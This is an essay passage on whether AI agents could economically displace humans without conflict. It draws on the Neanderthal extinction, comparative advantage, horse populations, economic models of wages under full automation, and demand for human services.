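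Biology kept the gap between Neanderthals and modern humans small, since both had large brains, needed similar food and raised children who took many years to grow up. Nothing comparable limits AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that the difference in thinking speed between AI systems and people could eventually resemble that between humans and plants. Thinking speed is not the same as competitive advantage, but there is no known limit to how large AI's competitive advantage could become.

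The pace of change could differ between the two cases even more than the size of the capability gap. If the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals had grown by 4 percent per generation, modern humans would have gone from 1 percent of the combined population to 99 percent in 234 generations, or nearly 6,000 years. If the ratio of agents' use of some resource to human use doubled every year, agents' share would rise from 1 percent to 99 percent in just over 13 years. *Becoming human in the age of AI* argues that the adaptability that let our species thrive on every continent will also shape how we evolve alongside AI. But people took tens of thousands of years to spread that far, and Neanderthals had adapted to several ice ages before they disappeared. Humans do have one advantage in a fast change because they can see it coming, and voters notice when electricity bills double. No Neanderthal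 could have noticed a shift of 4 percent per generation.

### Does intelligence decide who survives?

In a 2023 post on his blog, Economics from the Top Down, Blair Fix argues that the comparison is mistaken because evolution rewards competence, meaning the ability to survive and reproduce, rather than intelligence. Viruses, for example, take over cells without understanding genetics. Human bodies can digest food, repair themselves and reproduce, abilities that took billions of years to evolve and that language models lack. If people stopped repairing a model's servers and cut the power, he writes, it would last "a few seconds at best". Fix concludes that software without a self-sustaining body poses no existential risk.

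Fix's argument gives considerable reason to doubt that machines could outlive humanity on their own, though less than it did in 2023. One of Fix's examples of a skill that machines struggle to copy is driving, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. The argument is weaker against peaceful replacement, because an agent in a market doesn't need its own metabolism if it can buy electricity and hire technicians, much as city dwellers buy food that they couldn't grow. Wheat depends on farmers for nearly everything, yet it has displaced wild plants from much of the world's best land. In the same way, agents that depended entirely on some people could displace others. Fix's argument implies only that agents would need technicians until machines could do the repairs.

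He also argues that automation can't cause lasting mass unemployment, because companies that stop paying workers lose their customers. But a company that saves $1 million in wages may lose only $1,000 in sales to its own former staff, since they spent most of their pay elsewhere. Each company therefore has a reason to keep automating, even if all of them would be better off if they all stopped. Owners and agents can also be customers. Data centre operators, for example, buy chips, land and power whether or not human workers have jobs.

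### The fears of each period

The historian Peter Sahlins questions the familiar story itself, in which cleverer newcomers with better weapons conquered a primitive people. In Popular Archeology's *Ancient DNA in the Neanderthal Mirror* (2026), he calls it a colonial fable and argues that people have used Neanderthals to think about their own violence and threats to their own survival. The New York Review of Books describes how scholars of the early twentieth century, as colonialism spread, placed Neanderthals at an extinct stage in a progression toward the European gentleman. Sahlins and Osborne (2026) add, in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'*, that theories of the extinction often reflect the fears of the society that produced them. The archaeologist Rebecca Wragg Sykes, for instance, finished a book on Neanderthals during the Covid-19 pandemic and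 wondered whether an epidemic had played a part.

A theory that arose from fear can still be true, so its origin is not evidence against competition as the cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance. But it is a good reason to distrust the version that AI warnings usually borrow, in which the more intelligent species won because it was more intelligent. Much of the case for modern humans' superior intelligence rests on their survival, so it is circular to use the Neanderthals to prove that superior intelligence prevails.

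The Neanderthals' disappearance undermines the assumption that a capable population will keep its place as long as nobody sets out to destroy it. They vanished after hundreds of thousands of years, and in several models that fit the evidence, nobody attacks them. Replacement without war is therefore possible, but a single disputed case is very weak evidence of how likely it is. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from few observations, gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) when something has happened s times in n cases. With no cases the estimate is 1/2, and one peaceful replacement in one case raises it only to 2/3. Even that assumes that competition was the cause, that AI agents are the same kind of rival as modern humans, and that the Neanderthals are a typical example, although they are studied so much partly because they vanished. Introduced species provide a much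 larger sample, in which the weaker competitors have usually survived somewhere.

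## Does trade guarantee the less capable a living?

Unlike two species of grazer, people and AI agents can trade with each other. David Ricardo's 1817 theory of comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Some writers infer, almost correctly, that people will always find paid work, however capable agents become. But the theory doesn't predict how much that work will pay.

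### What the theory promises

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than its trading partner does. Suppose an economy has two goods, X and Y, and an AI running for an hour uses 100 units of energy and makes either 1,000 X or 100 Y. In the same hour, a person makes either 1 X or 1 Y.

| | X per hour | Y per hour | X given up for each Y |
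|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI is far better at making both X and Y, but it gives up 10 X for each Y it makes, while a person gives up only one. The person should therefore make Y. If she trades each Y to the AI's owner for 5 X, she ends the hour with 5 X instead of the one she could have made, and the owner gets a Y for 5 X instead of giving up 10 to make it. Both sides gain at any price between 1 and 10 X per Y.

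Improving at everything by the same proportion doesn't change who should do what. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, imagines a grower who gives up four carrots for every banana he grows and then becomes ten times as productive at both. He still gives up four carrots for every banana, so he should still trade carrots for bananas with a neighbour who gives up only two carrots to grow one.

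Now suppose that anyone can start another AI by paying for its energy. An AI uses 100 units of energy an hour and produces 100 Y, so competition pushes the price of Y down to one unit. By the same reasoning, the price of X falls to a tenth of a unit. The person earns one unit an hour, which buys 10 X. That is the best exchange rate in the range for her, so measured in X she captures the entire gain from trade. But if she needs 2 units to stay alive for every hour she works, she can't live on what she earns, even though the trade is fair and voluntary and she would be poorer still without it.

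### What if compute stays scarce?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024, Noah Smith argues that the supply of AI is limited because every use of it takes compute, and the world has only so much compute at any moment. Human work needs none. In his example, a unit of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. The AI is the better doctor, but using it as one would mean giving up the more valuable engineering work, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. Smith expects the work left to humans to pay well, because people in a society made extremely rich by AI would readily spend $300 on a haircut.

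This requires compute to stay scarce relative to its best uses. Suppose companies build data centres until they run short of valuable engineering work, and a unit of compute rents for only $900. An AI appointment is then worth $100 more to the patient than it costs, so the human doctor can charge at most $100 for an appointment worth $200. If the rent falls to $800, she has to charge nothing to compete.

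The same limit applies in the X and Y economy. If an hour of AI rents for p units of energy, making a Y by machine costs p/100, and nobody will pay a person more than that:

wage ≤ p/100

With unlimited AI, p is 100 and the wage is 1. The person earns the 2 units she needs only if an hour of AI rents for at least 200, twice the cost of its energy. If agents became ten times better at making Y, the rent would have to reach 2,000. Economists call the part of the rent above running costs a scarcity rent. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an automated economy and finds that compute keeps earning a scarcity rent only while computing capacity limits production.

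There are reasons to expect scarcity to last. Hendrickson points out that every new agent raises the demand for compute, and so its price. Smith cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* reports that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but argues that such declines may be nearing their end. It compares today's transistor spacing, about 48 nanometres, with the width of a carbon atom, 0.34 nanometres, and concludes that density can improve only 140-fold. But that is a ratio of lengths, and transistors cover an area, so it would in principle allow almost 20,000 times as many. Better software could also lower costs further.

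Smith goes further and says that comparative advantage holds however much compute there is, because a richer society always finds more valuable uses for compute. He is right that comparative advantage would still determine who does which job. But if agents became ten times better at making both X and Y, the person's Y would still buy exactly 10 X, and whether it bought enough food would depend on the price of food. The person's wage could stay the same measured in machine-made goods while falling measured in land and energy.

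Why compute is scarce therefore matters as much as how scarce it is. If chip factories are the limit, compute can rent for much more than its energy costs, and human wages rise with it. If energy is the limit, compute becomes more expensive, but so does everything people need to live, and the person in the example still earns one unit. Smith accepts this and compares it to farms along the Colorado River, which use most of the water and sometimes leave nearby households short. In his introduction to a 2026 repost, he says the essay can be read as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. Such laws would help workers by keeping the price of necessities down and the price of compute up. But people's living would then depend on keeping enough political influence to pass them.

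### Would cheap goods make up for low wages?

Pethokoukis (2022), in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, asked Korinek whether comparative advantage means that machines can never replace human labour, since rich countries gain from trading with poor ones. Korinek replied that the theory shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that either will earn enough to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that the survival of jobs is little reassurance, because anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage. He guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, but stresses that people would not necessarily go hungry, because they might live on dividends, welfare or charity.

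The usual answer to Korinek's point is that goods would become cheaper too. A reader of *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that wages could fall to any level but thinks the prices of things people want will probably fall as well. The outcome then depends on which falls faster. A reader of Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that AI would reduce the cost of running more AI faster than the cost of keeping a person alive, which seems to have a firmer lower limit.

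The second reader has the stronger argument where wages depend on the cost of a competing machine. In the X and Y economy, halving the cost of living would let the person break even. But if engineers also halved the energy an AI needs to make a Y, her wage would halve and she would again earn less than she needs to live. They could keep improving the machine for a long time, but a human body needs about 100 watts of food energy around the clock.

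The goods that become cheap are also unlikely to be the ones people need to live. Suppose a household spends $50 a day on things that agents can make almost free, such as legal advice and entertainment, and $50 on food, housing and energy. If the first group becomes free and the second triples in price because data centres compete for the same land and power, the household needs $150 a day instead of $100. With the first group free, it comes out ahead only if the price of necessities less than doubles. Philip Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, likewise finds in his simplest models that full automation reliably lowers wages only if machines are close substitutes for workers and production is limited by something in fixed supply, such as land. If agents made food and housing cheaper as well, low money wages might buy a comfortable life.

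Historical evidence seems to support the optimists. Tabarrok notes that workers have received 50 to 60 percent of total income for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over most of what people did in 1800. Less skilled workers' incomes also rose over the past three centuries, even as population growth and better transport brought them into competition with huge numbers of more capable people. He credits comparative advantage, since an engineer who works on an assembly line can't teach at a university at the same time.

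However, those more capable competitors also had to eat. Barnett explains that in an economy of humans only, wages can't stay below subsistence forever, because workers would die and the survivors could demand more. If agents can do all the work, wages can fall to what an agent needs to keep running, which could be much less than a person needs to live. Past competition between people therefore doesn't show what happens when the stronger competitor can live on less than the weaker one.

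### Are people like horses?

Horses are the standard example of workers whose comparative advantage didn't save them. Charles Dillon, in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, cites figures showing that the number of horses has fallen by 40 percent worldwide since 1890 and by 90 percent in Europe. Horses could still pull things, but they needed city land for stables and human time for their care, and motor vehicles made better use of both. Smith points out that food was not the main problem, since calories were becoming cheaper. This suggests that cheap food alone may not protect people.

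The fall in the horse population is a poor guide, though, to what would happen to the human population if people's labor became worthless. Owners decided how many foals to breed, and when horses were no longer profitable, they bred fewer and sent some to slaughter. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and the closest human equivalent to that slaughter is open conflict.

Tabarrok offers three other differences: engines were a near-perfect substitute for horses, while AI is an imperfect one for people; people can use new technology and horses can't; and people own AI and will spend its profits partly on things other people make. The first is a prediction about AI's limits, so it can't reassure anyone who assumes that agents will do most things better. The second holds only as long as a person with an agent produces more than the agent alone. A reader of his post points to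 chess, where human jobs have survived much stronger machines, but chess spectators pay to watch people play, and few bookkeeping clients would pay extra for a person to do the work.

The third difference matters most, because people can own shares in the companies that replace their labour, buy goods and vote on taxes, and horses could do none of these. People with enough property could live well without being useful to anyone. But someone who has only labour to sell has a vote and a claim on public support but no share of the profits, and is closer to the horse's economic position. The horses that remain also show that the three meanings of coexistence are separate. Horses have survived, and many riding horses live more comfortably than carthorses did, but they have no say in how many horses there will be.

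### How trade could defeat the better hunters

*How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion* (Horan, Bulte and Shogren, 2005) models how trade within one population can drive another to extinction. In the model, Neanderthals and modern humans hunt the same limited prey. Without trade, the species that is biologically less efficient, for example at hunting, eventually dies out. The economists then let modern humans specialize. Their best hunters hunt full time, their worst make clothes and tools, and the two groups exchange what they produce. According to The Economist's *Homo economicus?* (2005), the economists first gave the two species equal fertility, mortality and hunting ability, so that modern humans had no other advantage. Specialization gives everyone in the trading population more meat, which raises its birth rate. As that population grows, less prey remains for the Neanderthals.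 They die out between 2,500 and 30,000 years after the competition begins, depending on the model's settings, and can do so even if they are the better hunters.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Among both Neanderthals and modern humans, a good hunter can catch 6 kg of meat in a full day and a poor one 2 kg, but each person's clothes and tools take half a day to make. If both hunters do everything for themselves, the pair brings home 3 + 1 = 4 kg. If the good hunter hunts all day while the poor one makes gear for both, they have 6 kg to share. If Neanderthals are 25 percent better at hunting but only modern humans specialize, a Neanderthal pair gets 5 kg, still less than the modern pair's 6.

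Suppose each pair needs 4 kg a day to raise enough children to replace itself, and that catches shrink in proportion to the herds. Modern humans keep multiplying until the herds are down to two-thirds of their original size, when a pair catches exactly 4 kg. A Neanderthal pair then catches only 3.3 kg, so the Neanderthal population shrinks. Trade has given modern humans the lower R*, Tilman's term for the level of prey at which births balance deaths. The Neanderthals would have to be 50 percent better hunters to make up for it. Nobody has attacked or cheated the Neanderthals, but they are harmed by exchanges that benefit both parties and in which they took no part.

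The evidence that this happened is weaker than the argument that it could have. Shogren argues in a release on Newswise that early modern humans imported raw materials over long distances and kept innovating, while Neanderthal technology barely changed for thousands of years. The Economist adds that sea-shell jewellery has turned up far from the coast, and that modern humans' dwellings had separate spaces for different uses. But if Neanderthals swapped goods such as dried meat and hides, little trace would remain. The model's range of 2,500 to 30,000 years is also so wide that it would fit almost any extinction date. The model shows that trade could have been enough to drive Neanderthals extinct, but other models show the same for luck or low fertility.

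The same economists later asked why one species would trade and another wouldn't. *Coevolutionary Investments in Human Speech and Trade* (Horan, Bulte and Shogren, 2006) models trade as a coordination problem. Making tools full time is worthwhile only if enough hunters will offer meat for them, so a population can remain without trade even if all its members would gain from it. Better speech makes trade easier, and trade makes better speech more advantageous, but the vocal tract that modern speech requires makes breathing and chewing less efficient. One population could therefore evolve towards speech and trade while another evolves towards strength. In the model, speech and trade are more likely to evolve where people live close together, as the economists think they did in Africa. On this account, Neanderthals may have been intelligent enough to trade and only lacked trading partners.

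Chu (2022), in *Natural selection and Neanderthal extinction in a Malthusian economy*, leaves trade out and asks how land passes from one population to another. In his model, the two populations divide the land according to

Z₁/Z₂ = (N₁/N₂)^φ

where Z is the land each holds, N is its number of people and φ measures how strongly land follows numbers. Suppose one population outnumbers the other four to one. If φ is 1, it also holds four times as much land, so everyone has the same amount per head, and the population that raises more children on that amount eventually takes everything. If φ is 0.5, it holds only twice as much land. Each member of the smaller population then has twice as much as each member of the larger, eats better and raises more children, so the smaller population recovers when it becomes rare. Both persist whenever φ is below 1.

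The two populations may both persist but differ greatly in size. If land and labour count equally in food production and φ is 0.5, a population that is twice as good overall at getting food and raising children ends up 16 times as large as the other. With a tenfold advantage, it ends up 10,000 times as large. If φ is 0, neither population can take land from the other, whatever their sizes. Chu borrows his rule for dividing land from economic models of conflict, so land in his model may change hands by force. In a peaceful economy, φ would depend on who can afford land and whether the law limits what they may buy.

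Chu's model also implies that a population can live comfortably and still die out. If Neanderthals were stronger hunters but had fewer children, they would have eaten better than modern humans right up to their extinction.

### Would people be inside the trading network?

In the hunting example, access to trade mattered more than strength. If the Neanderthals had specialized as well, their 25 percent advantage would have given each pair 7.5 kg, and modern humans would have disappeared instead. The corresponding danger for humans is an economy in which AI agents trade mostly with each other, while people outside that trade compete with them for land and energy.

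People start out in the trading network because they own the agents. Smith's argument assumes that they will continue to own them, and one of his worries is that agents will own themselves. Owners who receive and spend the profits remain in the network as customers, even if they have nothing to sell. Workers need someone to want their labour, and comparative advantage guarantees this only if trading itself uses no resources. Suppose a buyer can get a Y from an agent for one unit of energy, while buying from a person takes an extra 0.3 units for instructions, checking and waiting. The buyer will give the person at most 0.7 units for a Y. If the extra energy exceeds one unit, the buyer won't take the person's Y even as a gift. A critic of Dillon's post says that comparative advantage doesn't meaningfully apply between people and very capable AI. Dillon answers that it always applies but doesn't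 matter, because wages can still go to zero, though the critic can also be right when trading uses resources.

Some people may be worth more to agents than others. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how companies combine human and machine workers. In the model, a company will pay more for a person than for a machine if the person's advantages, such as skill at coordinating others, are valuable enough. In one example, there are ten productive workers for every coordinator. As AI becomes more competent, the coordinators keep their jobs by moving from human teams to AI teams, while the productive workers leave employment. Wages fall for both groups during this shift. This is only one possible outcome of the model, but in it most people stop working even though nobody excludes them.

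People outside the agents' economy could in principle go on trading with each other, but they would still need land and energy. The bookkeeper could keep a baker's accounts in return for bread, just as the Neanderthals could go on hunting, but hunting didn't help them once the herds had thinned. In the X and Y economy, a person needs 2 units of energy to work for an hour and produces one Y. A landowner with 2 units to sell can get two Y from the agents' owners but only one from the worker, so selling to the worker means giving up half the proceeds. This is true even if the landowner is human and makes no other profit from AI. A separate human economy could last if its members owned enough land and energy to support themselves and kept them off the market. People with only their work to offer would depend on someone being willing to sell to them for less than the agents' owners would pay.

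## What happens to human wages when machines can do all the work?

Trade can benefit both people and machines without paying people enough to live on. Two economic models predict what people would earn under artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages either keep rising or collapse, depending mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages settle at the cost of the compute that would do the same work.

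### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh divide human work into very small tasks, such as adding up a column of numbers or recognizing the expression on a student's face. Machines need much more compute for some of these tasks than for others. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises each year. Production needs all the tasks, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Automation raises wages at first, because machines do the simple tasks in abundance and employers compete for people to do the rest.

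As automation spreads, however, the same number of workers crowd into fewer tasks. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, L the number of workers and K the number of machines, counted so that one machine does as much as one worker. Labour stops being scarce when

Φ/(1 − Φ) ≥ K/L

With ten machines for every worker, labour stops being scarce when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or 91 percent. With 100 machines per worker, the threshold is 99 percent. Beyond the threshold, there are more workers than the human-only tasks need, so some people do tasks that machines can also do, and nobody earns more than a machine does. In one illustration with ten machines per worker, wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent. New machines raise wages and the automation of more tasks eventually lowers them, so wages depend on which happens faster.

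If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, automation is never complete, and wages can rise forever as long as automation is slow enough. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, an almost fully automated economy can grow by 18 percent a year.

| Yearly decline in the share of tasks only people can do | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
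| More than 18% | None, after wages fall to what a machine earns |

In the last row wages collapse even though some tasks always remain for people.

The human brain has limited computing capacity, so there may well be a most complex task that people can do. If so, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. In Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first but collapse before then, when too few tasks remain to keep workers scarce. Their settings imply that the wage falls 64 percent, from 1.40 units of output to 0.50, while the economy goes on to grow 18 percent a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI takes over many tasks quickly but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around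 the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

The model has no subsistence level, so it can't show whether people could live on 0.50 units. That figure would rise if machines also took over research and made the whole economy more productive. But the hopeful results assume that people can keep adding machines without running short of anything else. Korinek and Suh also ran a version in which a tenth of all income goes to the owners of a fixed resource, such as land or minerals. In that version, even with slow automation and no limit on complexity, wages peaked after about ten years, and labour was no longer scarce after 25.

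### The compute ceiling on wages

Restrepo assumes that people eventually learn how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. The amount of each kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the hours people spend on it, Q is the compute machines spend on it, and α is the compute it takes to replace one hour of human work. Total output is

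Y = F(X₁, X₂, X₃, …)

F can be almost any rule for combining the different kinds of work, as long as doubling all of them doubles output.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if continued economic growth requires either more of it or an unlimited rise in its price. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and delivering goods. He calls work supplementary if the amount done can stay fixed while everything else grows, without the work becoming exorbitantly expensive. He suggests hospitality, arts and crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

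Machines eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work, since a fixed number of people couldn't keep up with a growing economy. This determines what people earn. Someone who does an hour of work with an α of 50 frees 50 units of compute for other uses. If each unit adds an amount A to output, the hour is worth

wage = A × α

People earn the most by choosing, from the jobs they can do, the one that would take a machine the most compute. Supplementary work pays even less than the cost of the compute needed to replace it, because employers would switch to machines if it paid more. The cost of compute therefore caps all wages. If an insurance company could replace an hour of a claims handler's work with ten hours on an AI chip that rents for $2 an hour, it would pay her at most $20 an hour.

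Labour's share of income goes to zero even if wages never fall. If H is the compute that would replace everyone's work, and Q is now the economy's total compute, labour's share can't exceed

H/(Q + H)

The computing power of human brains (H) stays fixed if the population does, while that of computers (Q) keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion brains perform 80,000 times as many operations as the computers. If compute doubled every year, computers would match brains in about 16 years, and labour's share of income would fall below 1 percent within another seven. Machines may need far more or less compute than a brain to do the same job, but that would change only the dates. People could live well on such a share if the economy were large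 enough, but they would find it hard to keep their influence because almost all income would go to the owners of compute.

### Why average wages could still rise

Restrepo also proves that people's total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. If 1 percent of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before AI, they would produce as much per head as people did then. If they contributed less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must contribute at least as much where they are, and competition means they are paid what they contribute.

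This proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If production also takes land, people in the zone have to outbid data centres for fields. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails for wages, but he expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and returns to land would still rise in total, though that helps only people who own land. The result also applies to the average wage, which could rise while surgeons became much poorer if their work turned out to need little compute and gardeners' work a lot.

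In *Discussion*, a published response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gains to workers much less certain. Restrepo's proof compares full automation with an economy that has no computers, but machines already make people today more productive. A worker whose skill machines can't yet copy may earn a premium for it. In Restrepo's own model, that premium vanishes when automation reaches the last task the worker can do, and the wage drops suddenly if a lack of better AI methods, rather than a shortage of compute, had been holding automation back. People could therefore earn more than they would without AI but less than they earn now. Thompson and colleagues also warn that the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power that workers no longer receive the value of what they contribute.

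They also doubt that compute will grow as fast as Restrepo assumes. Performance per dollar from ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. They cite an estimate that people would stay cheaper than computer vision systems at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. In 2025 the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of how well a system works out unfamiliar rules, was 16 percent, and they suggested that passing the human average of 62 percent might take many orders of magnitude more compute. But by November 2026, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent. Slow progress in hardware would delay the fall in labour's share, but better software can lower the ceiling on wages even if chips stop improving.

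### What if the compute needed keeps falling?

In Restrepo's model, the compute that each kind of work requires eventually stops falling, but so far it has been falling fast. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Three years at that rate reduce costs about as much as halving them every year for 11 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

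Suppose the compute needed to do the claims handler's job fell 13-fold a year while chips still rented for $2 an hour. Her $20 ceiling would fall to $1.54 after one year, 12 cents after two and less than a cent after three. At the slower rate of 3.23-fold a year, the ceiling would be $6.19 after one year and 59 cents after three.

Whether she becomes poorer depends on what she buys. If all work came to need 13 times less compute, and compute and skill were the only scarce inputs, everything would become 13 times cheaper along with her work. Her $1.54 would buy as much as $20 did. In Restrepo's formula, α would fall 13-fold, but A would rise 13-fold because each unit of compute would produce more, so real wages would not change.

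But she also needs food and housing. If scarce land keeps their price at $40 a day, she could pay for them with two hours of work at $20 an hour, but at $1.54 an hour she would have to work 26 hours a day, which is impossible. She also loses if her own job becomes easier to automate faster than other jobs do. If the compute needed for other work fell only 5-fold a year, her hourly wage would buy just 38 percent as many machine-made goods after one year and 15 percent after two.

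Rising chip rents would slow the fall. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in June 2026 that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though newer chips were better and the world had much more compute. Better models make each hour on a chip more valuable. But to keep the claims handler's ceiling at $20 through three years of 13-fold annual declines, the rent would have to rise from $2 to about $4,400 an hour.

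Benchmarks also measure only part of a job. A claims handler may have to calm an angry customer or notice that a story is inconsistent, and the compute needed for those tasks may fall more slowly. Epoch AI's figure is a reasonable guide to how quickly the ceiling falls for work that resembles a test, but not for entire occupations.

### Goods that people want from people

The ceiling on wages may not apply to work that buyers specifically want a person to do. The economist Alex Imas called this work the relational sector in an interview with Patel. It includes more than performers and artists. For example, a machine might do all of a doctor's paperwork, while patients pay extra for a person to tell them the diagnosis and support them.

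In *What will be scarce?*, Imas reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They paid 44 percent more for a human-made print when it was the only copy instead of one of many. For AI-made prints, the increase was only 21 percent. Imas infers that people see anything AI has helped to make as easy to reproduce. Art is a favourable case for human workers, though, since few people care who processed their insurance claim.

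Imas bases his larger argument on history. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do today. People can eat only so much, so as food became cheaper they spent their money on other things, and workers moved to the industries that supplied them. Imas cites research finding that rising incomes account for more than three-quarters of such shifts, because richer people want different things. He expects cheap machine-made goods to have the same effect, leaving people with more to spend on teachers, therapists, nurses and cooks. The sectors he expects to grow already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He accepts that labour's share of income may shrink, but argues that it will remain substantial.

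Restrepo suspects that compute could replicate even the human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly, never tires and matches the world's best therapists, and asks whether you would still insist on seeing a person. If not, therapy merely has a high α, and therapists' wages have a high ceiling. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom spectators pay to watch struggle. No amount of compute can replace that struggle, so athletes' wages have no ceiling. But the economy could still grow without limit while such work remained human, so their example doesn't show that labour would keep its share of income. The effect on wages depends on how many jobs resemble sport more than therapy.

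Philip Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that even a mild taste for human services could keep labour's share high. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services that each person consumes. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services no more than 1. But each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and prices reflect what the last unit adds. If L stays at 1, human services receive 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. People would spend nearly everything on each other because they already had all the machine-made goods they could enjoy.

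Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero in the long run. One reason is that machines would keep providing new things to want. In the interview he imagined a Mongolian of the distant past predicting that people with plenty of yurts, yogurt and horses would spend the rest of their money on singers. Their descendants instead bought many other things, and now spend a negligible share of their money on singers. People might also spend more on things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches, or on contests such as lawsuits, in which each side wants more machine work than the other. Human company also takes time. Someone who prefers driverless taxis won't take one with a driver even if it is free, and someone who spends an evening with a human pianist gives up whatever machines can offer by then.

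Imas replied that performers are the wrong comparison, because care and teaching already make up much of the economy. That is a fair objection to Trammell's example, but current spending on these services doesn't show how much people value having a human provide them. Until recently no machine could teach a class or comfort a patient, so parents who pay a teacher are paying for the lessons as well as for a human teacher. To separate the two, economists would have to offer people equally good lessons with and without a human teacher and measure how much more they would pay for the human. Imas said nobody has collected such data for the economy as a whole.

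Governments could also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which society might keep for humans even after machines could do them. In their model, enough such jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing even when full automation was possible. If a government chose the pace of automation that made wages grow fastest, the economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of the output it could have had. It might also be hard to defend keeping human judges if machines proved fairer.

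### Who would pay for human company?

Even a strong taste for human services creates no income for people who have nothing to spend. Patel pointed out in the interview that money flows out of a human service economy but not necessarily back in. A barista spends some of her wages on machine-made goods, and the machines that make them don't buy coffee. Suppose people spend a share h of their income on each other's services and the rest on machine-made goods. Let R be the income they get from outside, such as dividends or public payments, and W their total wages, all of which come from human services. Then W = h(R + W), which gives

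W = R × h/(1 − h)

If people spend half their income on services from other people (h = 0.5), every $100 they receive from property or public support (R) leads to another $100 in wages. The first recipients spend $50 on other people's services, those people spend $25, and so on. If h is 90 percent, $100 leads to $900 in wages. But if R is zero, wages are also zero, however strongly people prefer human services, unless they can meet all their needs without buying anything from machines. Human services can therefore spread income from property or public support among more people, but can't replace it.

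How widely paid human work spreads income depends on who owns the property. A rich person is awake for about 5,800 hours a year. If ten people attended to her throughout that time, they would fill about 29 full-time jobs, so a million such owners would employ 29 million people. Owners can also employ people by buying handmade furniture and clothes, which takes less of their own time. But a few million rich households are unlikely to employ billions of people at good wages, and the people they did employ would depend heavily on their tastes. If ownership were widespread, most people could be customers as well as workers.

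Property may also end up with people who have little interest in human services. Trammell argues that owners who always want more machines will save more than those who would rather spend, and will eventually hold most of the wealth. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes that earn 5 percent a year. One spends all her returns on human services and the other reinvests all of his. After a century he is 131 times as rich as she is. Imas replied that rich industrialists of the past built libraries and eventually died, and Trammell added that their children or foundations then spent the money. Spending and death limited those fortunes, but they would not limit one held by a company or trust that kept reinvesting, or by someone who lived for centuries.

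For stable coexistence, demand for human services would also have to recover when people became rare. Dividing the formula by the number of people, N, gives the average wage:

W/N = (R/N) × h/(1 − h)

If the population halved and heirs kept all the property, R would stay the same and the average wage would double. People could then afford more children, as in a population that passes the invasion test. But if R consisted of a fixed public payment to each person, R would also halve and the average wage would stay the same. If people lost property faster than their numbers fell, the average wage would fall. Having fewer workers doesn't raise wages by itself, because when only humans want human services, the number of customers falls too.

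In a very small population, h might fall as well. A few scattered villages couldn't support an orchestra, which needs thousands of listeners within reach. People there would have fewer human services to choose from and might spend more on machine-made goods. Like the mate shortage in the simulations of small Neanderthal groups, this problem worsens as the population shrinks.

The outcome would be different if AI agents with their own money also wanted human company. Their demand wouldn't shrink with the human population, so each remaining person would become more valuable to them, as a rare breed of horse does to horse lovers. But Imas sees no reason to expect that an AI making its own decisions would prefer to deal with humans.

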